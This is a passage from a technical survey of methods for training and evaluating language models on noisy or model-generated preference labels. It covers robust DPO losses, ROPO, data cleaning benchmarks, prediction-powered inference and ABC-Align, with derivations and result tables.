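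The results are more favourable on reasoning tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems. Pairing responses from a 7-billion-parameter model with responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, without checking the answers, worked about as well as pairing verified right and wrong answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Using a stronger model for the preferred responses hardly changed the trained model's maths results but steadily improved its results in science and coding.

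Lee and colleagues had one model write all the responses and chose pairs by whether the final answers were right. The student scored 71.1% on maths before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, whichever combination of right and wrong answers they used. Even training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones helped slightly. If the difference in correctness caused the improvement, reversing it should have made the student worse, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Some of the gain must therefore come from other features of the reasoning, from DPO itself or from chance.

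Lee and colleagues also had a judge rate the reasoning in each pair. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. This saves training time, but it again requires a judge, which the size rule was meant to replace.

The size rule works only within a family of models. Gemma2-2B averaged 45.4% on Curci and colleagues' benchmarks, while Qwen1.5-4B, a model twice its size, averaged 36.0%. To mix models from different families, the researchers had to rank them by scores on maths, coding and instruction-following tests. On a new task without such tests, a developer would need some trusted labels to check which model is better.

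## Loss functions and data cleaning that allow for wrong labels

A developer who knows that some labels are wrong, but not which ones, can change the loss so that errors do less harm, or remove suspect pairs before training. Both approaches have worked well against randomly flipped labels. On labels that models produced, the modified losses have had mixed results, and two of the best-known ones often do worse than plain DPO. The best cleaning results come from removing pairs when most of a group of other reward models disagree with the label.

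### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as probably right instead of certainly right. The developer chooses an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$, and the loss mixes the DPO loss for the label as given with the DPO loss for the reversed label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad \ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$$

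As before, $m$ is the student's margin in favour of the labelled winner. Smoothing reduces the force that a pair exerts on the margin from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the force reaches zero at a margin of 1.39, and the loss pulls larger margins back down. Plain DPO keeps pushing the margin up however large it gets, so smoothing limits how far the margin can grow when the student memorises a mislabelled pair.

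Smoothing adds to the shrinkage that flipped labels cause rather than undoing it. In the running example, people prefer A with probability 0.9, and 20% flips reduce this to 0.74, which is what DPO learns. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, cDPO learns $0.2 + 0.6\times0.74 = 0.64$. The score gap falls from 2.20 without flips to 1.05 for DPO and 0.59 for cDPO. The ranking is unchanged, but at the same $\beta$ a smaller gap makes the student write the worse response more often.

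### Robust DPO

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues, corrects the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Let $\hat\ell(m)$ be the corrected loss for a label that gives the student a margin of $m$. If the true label has margin $m$, the dataset contains that label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and its reverse with probability $\varepsilon$. The average corrected loss should equal the DPO loss on the true label, whichever response is really better:

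$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m) = \ell(m)$$
$$\varepsilon\,\hat\ell(m) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(-m) = \ell(-m)$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The numerator subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels, and the denominator restores the scale. If the student favours the truly better response in a pair by a margin of 1, the DPO loss on the correct label is 0.31. The table shows the corrected loss for the same pair.

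| Flip rate | Loss if the label is right | Loss if it is wrong | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 1.44 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| 20% | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| 40% | −1.69 | 3.31 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| 49% | −24.19 | 25.81 | 0.31 | 25 |

The average is always correct, but the individual values spread out as the flip rate nears one half. Their variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,m^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

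so at 49% it takes well over a thousand times as many pairs as at 20% to estimate the loss equally well.

Robust DPO's correction adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the size of each pair's gradient with respect to its margin $m$, which is one third when $\varepsilon=0.2$. The additions from right and wrong labels balance when data is plentiful, but they may not when each pair has only one label and the student can memorise it. As the margin on a memorised pair grows, its loss approaches $-\varepsilon m/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which has no lower limit. Robust DPO therefore rewards memorisation more than plain DPO does, so early stopping probably matters more.

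The guarantee described earlier applies to this loss. In full, the trained student's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. The factor $\kappa$ is large when the starting model's responses vary too little to reveal some of the features that matter. The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible margins, and it shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows. The bound is therefore uninformative for very small and very large $\beta$.

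In the film-review experiment, with 40% of labels flipped and $\varepsilon$ set to match, robust DPO scored 0.99 at every checkpoint, the same as training on clean labels. Plain DPO ended at 0.88 and cDPO at 0.83. Chowdhury and colleagues also applied both corrections to a reward model and then trained the student with PPO. The student scored 0.78 with no correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. The conditions were favourable because the flips were random, their rate was known, and the researchers had discarded pairs with nearly equal sentiment.

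The flip rate in Anthropic's dialogues was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of $\varepsilon$ and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. Robust DPO then improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred replies by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

A wrong guess at the flip rate can be costly. If the labels favour A with probability $q$, robust DPO fits

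$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $q=0.74$, this probability is 0.80 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, the correct 0.90 for $\varepsilon=0.2$, and 1.10 for $\varepsilon=0.3$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so with $\varepsilon=0.3$ the loss has no minimum and the student keeps widening the margin for as long as training continues.

Liang and colleagues compared robust DPO with plain DPO on two student models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and three datasets. Robust DPO did worse in all six cases when they flipped no labels and better in all six when they flipped 40% of the labels. When they flipped 20%, it helped Llama-2-7B on every dataset but Mistral-7B on none.

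### A loss with a bounded term

ROPO, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, gives less force than DPO does to pairs whose labels the student strongly disagrees with. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[\,\ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\,\big]$$

with $\alpha=14$ in the main experiments, so the second term dominates. That term lies between 0 and 1 however strongly the student disagrees with the label. Its average over random flips is

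$$(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-m) + \eta\,\sigma(m) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\sigma(-m)$$

Flipped labels only rescale this loss term and add a constant, so its best solution is the same for any flip rate below one half, and the developer doesn't need to know the rate. But that solution gives the more popular response a preference probability of 1, whether people split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. Liang and colleagues keep a small amount of the DPO loss partly to preserve the difference between such splits.

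At a margin of 2.5 in favour of the better response, ROPO gives a mislabelled pair 1.8 times the gradient weight of a correctly labelled one, compared with 12 times for DPO. If one label in five is wrong, the correct labels together therefore have more than twice the weight of the wrong ones under ROPO at this margin.

ROPO also filters the data between rounds of training:

1. Train the student with the loss above.
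2. Drop the 20% of pairs with the highest loss.
3. For each dropped pair, have the student write new responses to the prompt. Pair them with the original responses, always labelling the original as better, and keep the new pair with the lowest loss.
4. Train again on the updated data.

Liang and colleagues say the bounded term makes the filter more accurate. Of the fifth of pairs with the highest loss, 60% had flipped labels under ROPO's loss, compared with 34% under DPO's. The third step uses a crude rule that is wrong whenever the student model has become better than the dataset.

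The table averages the win rates over the six combinations of student and dataset.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.3% | 59.3% | 55.3% |
| Conservative DPO | 59.9% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Robust DPO | 63.4% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| ROPO | 74.9% | 74.1% | 73.0% |

ROPO lost only 2 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, while DPO lost 10. But ROPO was almost 10 points ahead of DPO with no labels flipped, mostly because of the summarisation task, so part of its advantage may come from the extra responses in step 3 rather than from tolerance to wrong labels.

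One ablation added the method's parts one at a time, using Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped. DPO scored 82.7%, the new loss raised this to 86.3%, and filtering raised it to 88.1%. Adding the resampled pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The loss contributed about twice as much as filtering in this ablation, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. With no added flips, the loss and the filter together scored 89.4%, slightly below DPO's 90.6%.

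### Using the labeller's own uncertainty

A single $\varepsilon$ applies equally to obvious and difficult pairs. A model labeller can improve on this by giving each pair a soft label $\hat p$, its estimated probability that the first response is better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, the PaLM 2-XS study described earlier, derived these probabilities from the labeller's scores for the answers "(1)" and "(2)", averaged over both orders of the responses.

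Conservative DPO can use soft labels by replacing $1-\varepsilon$ with $\hat p$. Geometric averaging instead replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric mean of the two responses' probabilities, and the loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,m\big)$$

Afzali and colleagues use the same factor, $2\hat p-1$, as a confidence weight, but they multiply the whole loss by it.

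The two methods differ most when $\hat p$ is close to 0.5. Suppose $\hat p=0.55$ and the student's margin is 2.5. Conservative DPO lowers the margin, with a gradient of magnitude 0.37, because the student's preference probability is higher than the labeller's. Geometric averaging raises the margin, but with a gradient of magnitude only 0.04, so the pair has little effect on training.

In the experiments, PaLM 2-L supplied both the soft labels and the final judgements. The table gives the students' win rates against PaLM 2-L's own responses.

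| Data | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogues | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogues | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, without the most confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, mostly low-confidence labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Geometric averaging beat DPO by 1.5 to 2.7 points, while conservative DPO trailed DPO on five of the six datasets. But conservative DPO had the highest average accuracy at predicting preferences on pairs that included responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which the students had not seen in training. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to between 62% and 66% on those pairs. Matching the labeller's probabilities closely made the student better at judging responses but worse at writing them, which is another reason not to rely on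 held-out preference accuracy.

Soft labels help only if the labeller is less confident when it is wrong. Other methods estimate each label's reliability during training. *RE-PO* (2025) computes the probability that each label is right and gives less weight to labels with a low probability. One UltraFeedback prompt asked for a single category number and nothing else. The response labelled as better gave the right number but added a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, and RE-PO gave the label a weight of about 0.04. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weighting function by optimising a second objective alongside the student's loss.

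Such weights can be only loosely related to label errors. Cho, Kim and Kim flipped 20% of labels at random and found that 30% of the pairs in the fifth that GAPO weighted least had flipped labels, compared with 17% in the fifth it weighted most. GAPO also takes about twice as long per training step as SimPO.

### Removing suspect pairs or flipping them

Cleaning the data before training works with any loss. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. The methods identify suspect pairs in several ways:

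- GPT-4o scores both responses and flags the pair if the labelled loser scores higher.
- Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself, flag the pairs with the smallest average score gap in favour of the labelled winner.
- Six public reward models vote, and flag the pair if all of them, or more than half, reject the label.
- Heuristics look at the prompts and responses, for example keeping the 6,000 most complex prompts.

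For most of these, Yeh and Li tested both removing the flagged pairs and flipping their labels. They then trained Llama3-8B by imitation and DPO, and scored its responses with a separate gold reward model.

| Cleaning | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
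| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Across all the methods with both versions, removing beat flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons. Flipping beat no cleaning at all in only three.

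Removing pairs flagged as mislabelled can help more than flipping their labels. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 200 pairs, of which 120 are really mislabelled. By the $(1-2\eta)^2 n$ rule, where $\eta$ is the fraction of wrong labels and $n$ is the number of pairs, the original data are equivalent to 360 correctly labelled pairs. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 800 with 10% wrong, equivalent to 512. Flipping their labels instead keeps all 1,000 pairs, with 16% wrong, equivalent to 462. In this example, flipping is better only when more than about 70% of the flagged labels are wrong.

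Flipping a label also makes sense only if one response is better than the other. When Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged in HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses were often generic or invented, so the student would have learned little from either label.

Smaller datasets often give better results than larger ones. Removing 30% of Anthropic's dialogues by reward gap raised the gold reward from 6.00 to 6.33, and keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts raised it to 6.72. The second result is not evidence about wrong labels, since that method doesn't use the labels. On UltraFeedback, removing pairs by reward gap lowered the score at every level tested. The score was 3.99 with 10% removed and 3.73 with 40% removed. Yeh and Li report that removing 20–30% works best, but the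 scores rise and fall irregularly, and the main comparison uses the best share for each dataset.

Removal by majority vote is the most reliable method in the benchmark. It raised the gold reward in 30 of 32 combinations of loss function and dataset. Across five base models, it helped every time on Anthropic's dialogues and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten cases on the other two datasets. The voting models were trained on other preference data, so this method uses information that a modified loss doesn't have. Their judgments may also partly overlap with those of the gold reward model.

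One result suggests that chance affects these scores considerably. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing those pairs and others that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48.

### When the errors follow a pattern

The main objection to these losses is that they treat errors as random flips, while the errors of model labellers follow patterns. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists mistakes by judges and reward models as sources of noise in preference labels, and argues that more data will probably not settle the underlying uncertainty about what people prefer. Its loss guards against a range of possible errors in the labeller's preference probabilities.

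A correction for random flips can fail with the length-biased labeller from earlier, which was 80% accurate and made mistakes only when the better response was shorter. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$ fits the target $(q-0.2)/0.6$. On pairs whose better response is shorter, $q=0.5$ and the correction leaves it at 0.5. On the other pairs, $q=1$ and the target is 1.33, so the student widens the margin without limit. The student still doesn't learn to prefer a good short answer to a poor long one.

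Filtering by loss can do more damage. If the student scores longer responses slightly higher, the pairs with the highest loss are those whose labels correctly favour a good short answer. These pairs make up 20% of the data, so dropping the 20% with the highest loss removes exactly these pairs and leaves only labels that favour the longer response. The developer can't detect this from the labels alone, because people who really valued length that much would produce the same labels.

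Two results fit this account. Dr.DPO fell below chance when Cho, Kim and Kim flipped labels by length. In image experiments by Pham and colleagues, label smoothing and two other remedies beat DPO on random flips but did worse than DPO on Qwen's labels.

UltraFeedback allows a wider comparison because its labels come from GPT-4's scores. The table shows results with no added label flips. The first two rows are win rates from Liang and colleagues, and the last row is gold rewards from Yeh and Li.

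| Student | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | Majority vote, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90.6% | 76.3% | 87.0% | 91.1% | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 60.5% | 54.0% | 57.8% | 68.9% | – |
| Llama3-8B | 4.11 | – | 3.66 | – | 4.25 |

Conservative and robust DPO did worse than plain DPO wherever they were tested. Robust DPO also scored lower than DPO on the other three PrefCleanBench datasets, by 0.7 to 1.8 points of gold reward. ROPO and removal by majority vote helped, although ROPO's gain for Mistral-7B was negligible.

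The win rates are a flawed test of how well a method handles patterned errors, because GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the responses. A student that had learned GPT-4's biases would have scored higher as a result, and a remedy that removed those biases could have lowered the score. The PaLM 2-L results for geometric averaging have the same problem. Robust DPO's poor result with Llama3-8B does not, because a separate reward model scored the responses.

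*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses one kind of pattern, for image generators. An image can have better detail but follow the prompt less closely, and a single label hides this conflict. Semi-DPO, the method in the paper, first trains a model on pairs in which one image is better in every respect. It then discards the labels on the conflicting pairs, has the trained model relabel them, and repeats the process. Liu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results without extra human labels. The method should partly protect a student from a labeller that overvalues one aspect. The protection is limited because the initial training pairs contain no information about how to trade one aspect against another, so the relabelling depends on whatever trade-off the model already makes.

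## Combining a few true labels with many synthetic ones

A developer with a few hundred true labels can use them to measure a labeller's accuracy and to correct some of the harm its mistakes cause in training. Agreement among several labellers can replace true labels only if their mistakes are independent, which is rarely the case. If a correction removes a labeller's bias completely, the number of true labels limits how far the uncertainty can fall, however many synthetic labels the developer adds. Frankel and colleagues' training method, ABC-Align, gets past this limit by leaving some of the bias in. It beat the alternatives in all their experiments with language models, but some of the results are hard to explain.

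### Measuring accuracy with true labels

The direct way to estimate a labeller's accuracy is to have it label a random sample of pairs whose true labels are known. If it is right on a share $\hat a$ of $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a\,(1-\hat a)}{n}}$$

For a labeller that agrees with 80% of the true labels, the margin of error is 8 points with 100 true labels and 2.5 points with 1,000. A hundred labels are enough to distinguish this labeller from random guessing, but not from a labeller that is 75% accurate.

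Finding a pattern in the errors takes more labels, because each group of pairs is smaller than the whole sample. If the better response is shorter in 40% of pairs, a sample of 100 contains only about 40 of them. A sample that size would expose the length-biased labeller described earlier, which was right on half of those pairs and all of the others. But noticing a smaller drop in accuracy, from 80% to 70% on pairs whose better response is shorter, would take several hundred true labels. The sample also has to come from the pairs that the labeller will label.

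If a judge's error rates are known, we can correct the win rate it reports. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of a student's real wins but counts 30% of its losses as wins. If the reported win rate is 66%, the true rate is $(0.66-0.30)/(0.90-0.30) = 60\%$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates to estimate a model's score.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

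With three or more labellers, it is sometimes possible to estimate accuracy without any true labels. Suppose the labellers judge the same pairs and make their mistakes independently. Labellers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ then agree on a share

$$A_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

of the pairs. If $c = 2a-1$ measures how far a labeller is above guessing, this simplifies to $2A_{12}-1 = c_1c_2$. Three labellers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce these agreement rates:

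| Labellers | Agreement, $A$ | $2A-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Someone who saw only the agreement rates could work backwards. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves $c_1^2$, so

$$c_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

and the first labeller's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the others. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates, so the method also has to assume that the labellers are better than chance.

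In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that alternates between estimating the true labels and each labeller's error rates until the estimates stop changing. Snorkel, a system for labelling data with handwritten rules, applies the same idea to the rules' votes and gives each label a probability.

Taking the majority vote of the three labellers barely improves accuracy, from 90% of pairs for the best labeller alone to 90.2%. Unanimous agreement is more useful for finding reliable labels, because all three agree on 51% of pairs and are right on 98.8% of those.

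The method fails when the labellers make the same errors. For example, all three might choose the worse response in a fifth of pairs because it is so long, while behaving as before on the other pairs.

| Labeller | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 64% | 85% |
| Third | 56% | 78% |

Shared mistakes make labellers agree more often, so the method overestimates their accuracy. More unlabelled pairs would not help. Li and Cai point out that a small number of true labels can reveal an error that all the labellers make, while disagreements among labellers cannot. This is a serious problem for model judges, because the best judges in PRIMEAPE often made the same mistakes.

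### Simple rules on real preference data

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel et al., 2024) tested Snorkel on preference pairs. Individual rules marked a response as better if it was longer, harder to read, more positive in tone or less varied in vocabulary, or if it contained more numbers. Other rules looked for phrases that suggested which response was better and, in Anthropic's dialogues, for offensive words. The researchers chose the rules by studying a sample of labelled pairs, so the method still needed some true labels.

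The table compares the combined rules with the length rule alone on those same pairs. Where the length rule made no choice, the figures are calculated as if a coin toss had decided.

| Dataset | Length rule alone | All rules combined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 52.1% | 53.2% |
| UltraFeedback, original overall scores | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated scores | 66.6% | 66.0% |
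| MT-Bench | 69.0% | 67.8% |

Adding the other rules gained about a point on two datasets and lost about a point or less on the others. This is probably because the rules overlap. Longer responses tend to contain more numbers and to repeat more words, so several of the votes partly reflect length.

Hauptvogel and colleagues then trained reward models on a small set of true labels plus the rule-based labels to which Snorkel assigned the highest confidence. They measured performance by F1, a score similar to accuracy. With about 14,500 true labels from Anthropic's dialogues, adding rule-based labels never raised the score. With about 2,900, adding them raised the best score from 53.8% to 54.7%. On the original version of UltraFeedback, adding 1,890 high-confidence labels to 2,419 true ones raised the score from about 61% to 63.4%, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3%.

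The largest improvement was on MT-Bench, from 71.2% to 78.2%, where the researchers applied the rules to 16,522 newly generated pairs. That test set contained only 386 pairs, so the results were erratic. On every dataset, the researchers tried several quantities of added labels and reported the one that scored best on the test pairs, so the reported gains are larger than a developer should expect.

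### Subtracting the labeller's bias

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, uses true labels to estimate a labeller's average error and subtracts that error from the labeller's estimate. Suppose a judge compares a student with its starting version on 10,000 prompts and gives the student a win rate of 70%. People compare the two on another 100 prompts, chosen at random, and give the student a win rate of 60%, while the judge gives it 68% on the same 100. The judge seems to overrate the student by 8 points, so the corrected win rate is 62%.

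In general, let $s$ be 1 if the student really won and 0 if it lost, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict. With $N$ prompts for the judge alone and $n$ for people and the judge together, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i}_{\text{judge's estimate}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)}_{\text{correction}}$$

The estimate is right on average for any pattern of errors in the synthetic labels if the prompts with true labels and the prompts with synthetic labels are random samples from the same source. The same is true of DeDPO, which applies this correction to the DPO loss.

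A poor judge can make the estimate noisier than the true labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde s_j\right)$$

With $\lambda=0$ the judge has no effect, and with $\lambda=1$ the formula is the one above. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the best $\lambda$ and an unlimited supply of verdicts make $n$ true labels worth at most

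$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

For preference labels with random errors and the two responses in random order, $\rho = 1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the flip rate. The formula then gives these limits:

| Labeller's accuracy | Most that 1,000 true labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1,042 |
| 70% | 1,190 |
| 80% | 1,563 |
| 90% | 2,778 |
| 95% | 5,263 |

By the $(1-2\eta)^2$ rule from earlier, a million labels with 20% flipped at random are as informative as 360,000 correct ones. The correction gains the equivalent of fewer than 600 extra true labels from them because it does not rely on the errors being random, so their effect has to be measured, which requires true labels.

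### Why a judge at most halves the labels needed

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, use this formula to bound how much a judge can help in testing new models. They assume that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test succeeds at its task. In that case $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of true labels. They also prove that no other unbiased method based on random samples of yes-or-no scores can do better.

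An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model fails on 10% of questions and the judge is wrong about 10% of its answers. Even if the judge catches every failure, it also marks an equal number of correct answers as failures, and nobody can tell the two groups apart without true labels. In this case, $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and each true label is worth 1.8 true labels used without the judge.

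Skipping the correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. Two better models get all of those right and some others too, for true scores of 85% and 95%. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, the first model scores 95% and the second 85%, because the key marks a model wrong wherever it corrects the judge's mistake. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. An answer key from Llama 3 70B, which got 79% of the questions right, put the ten best models badly out of order.

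The savings on real benchmarks were usually well below the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, they reached a factor of two only when the strongest judge available at the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two when the model under test was better than the judge.

A developer measuring a student's win rate may be outside the theorem's conditions, since a judge can be 80% accurate while the student wins only 60% of comparisons. The saving is still modest in that example, where each true label is worth 1.5 true labels used alone if the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses. Larger savings require a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model it tests. If the judge makes half as many, for example, each true label is worth at most four. This is possible when checking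 an answer is much easier than producing it.

### When correction makes an estimate worse

In theory, PPI++ never does worse than the true labels alone, because it can set $\lambda$ to zero for a useless labeller. But the developer has to estimate the best $\lambda$ from the same few true labels, and errors in that estimate add noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate when this noise outweighs the benefit. For normally distributed data and unlimited synthetic labels, PPI++ helps only if

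$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

This threshold applies when the same true labels are used both to choose $\lambda$ and to compute the estimate. Cross-fitting, a safer procedure, splits the true labels in half, chooses $\lambda$ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Its threshold is higher, at $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$.

The table converts the cross-fitting threshold into label accuracy, again using $\rho=1-2\eta$. Preference labels are not normally distributed, so the accuracies are only a rough guide. The last column holds for any distribution.

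| True labels | Accuracy needed for synthetic labels to help | Extra variance if they are pure guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 11% |
| 50 | 60% | 4% |
| 100 | 57% | 2% |
| 500 | 53% | 0.4% |

With 100 true labels, most labellers in the studies described so far would pass, and using one that fails does little harm. With only 20, there is a real risk of harm. Mani and colleagues tested cross-fitting on protein data, using predictions that had a 0.81 correlation with the truth. It improved the estimate only when there were at least 20 true labels, whereas the formula for normally distributed data gives a threshold of about 8.

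Without cross-fitting, the estimates were often more accurate, but their confidence intervals were too narrow. With 20 true labels, only 87% of the intervals contained the true value. A developer comparing two labellers or two students on a small trusted set could therefore conclude that a difference is reliable when it isn't.

### From correcting estimates to correcting training

PP-SSL, from *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025), applies the same correction to training. Each training step uses a small batch of $n$ pairs with true labels and a larger batch of $N$ pairs with only synthetic ones. The labeller also labels the small batch, which gives three average gradients:

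- $g$, from the true labels on the small batch
- $g_f$, from the synthetic labels on the small batch
- $G_f$, from the synthetic labels on the large batch

PP-SSL updates the student with

$$g + \lambda\,(G_f - g_f)$$

The two synthetic gradients are equal on average, so the bracketed term reduces noise without adding bias. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during training and provably does about as well as it would if the best value were known from the start. Mani and colleagues note that their warning also applies to the average gradient, although the effect on the finished model is harder to calculate.

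PP-SSL cannot escape the limit that comes from having few true labels. Frankel and colleagues show that even with the best $\lambda$, the variance of its gradient is at least

$$\frac{S}{n}, \qquad S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of a single pair's gradient under its true label and under its synthetic label, and $C$ is the covariance between the two gradients. $S$ is therefore the part of the true-label variance that the synthetic labels cannot predict, and increasing $N$ does not reduce it.

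### How ABC-Align trades bias for variance

ABC-Align replaces PP-SSL's single weight with two, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat g = a\,g + b\,G_f + (1-a-b)\,g_f$$

Setting $a=1$ gives PP-SSL, with $b$ in the role of $\lambda$. Setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ gives ordinary training on synthetic labels. Let $B$ be the size of the difference between the average gradient under synthetic labels and the average gradient under true ones. The expected squared error of the combined gradient is

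$$\underbrace{(1-a)^2B^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{(1-a-b)^2\sigma_f^2 + a^2\sigma^2 + 2a(1-a-b)C}{n} + \frac{b^2\sigma_f^2}{N}}_{\text{variance}}$$

Only $a$ affects the bias, so a developer can accept a little bias by lowering $a$ and then choose $b$ to reduce the variance. With a very large $N$ and the best $b$, the error simplifies to $(1-a)^2B^2 + a^2S/n$. The value of $a$ that minimises it is

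$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

and the error that remains is $a^*S/n$. The table shows an example with $B^2=0.01$ and $S=1$.

| True labels, $n$ | Best weight, $a^*$ | Error, synthetic only | Error, no bias allowed | Error, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0067 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.0017 |

With 50 true labels, removing all the bias is worse than ignoring it, and the mixture has a third of the unbiased method's error. With 500, the correction is reliable enough that tolerating some bias reduces the error by only 17%. The method trains on synthetic labels alone if the labeller is perfect ($B=0$), and becomes PP-SSL as $a^*$ approaches 1, which happens when the labeller is badly biased.

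Nobody knows $B$ in advance, so the method estimates the best weights as it trains. For reward models and DPO, it starts with true labels only and adjusts $a$ and $b$ after each step to lower an estimate of the error. For GRPO, it estimates each term of the formula directly. To estimate $B^2$, it splits the small batch into halves, finds the difference between the true-label and synthetic-label gradients in each, and multiplies the two differences. Chance variation in the two halves is unrelated, so on average only the bias remains.

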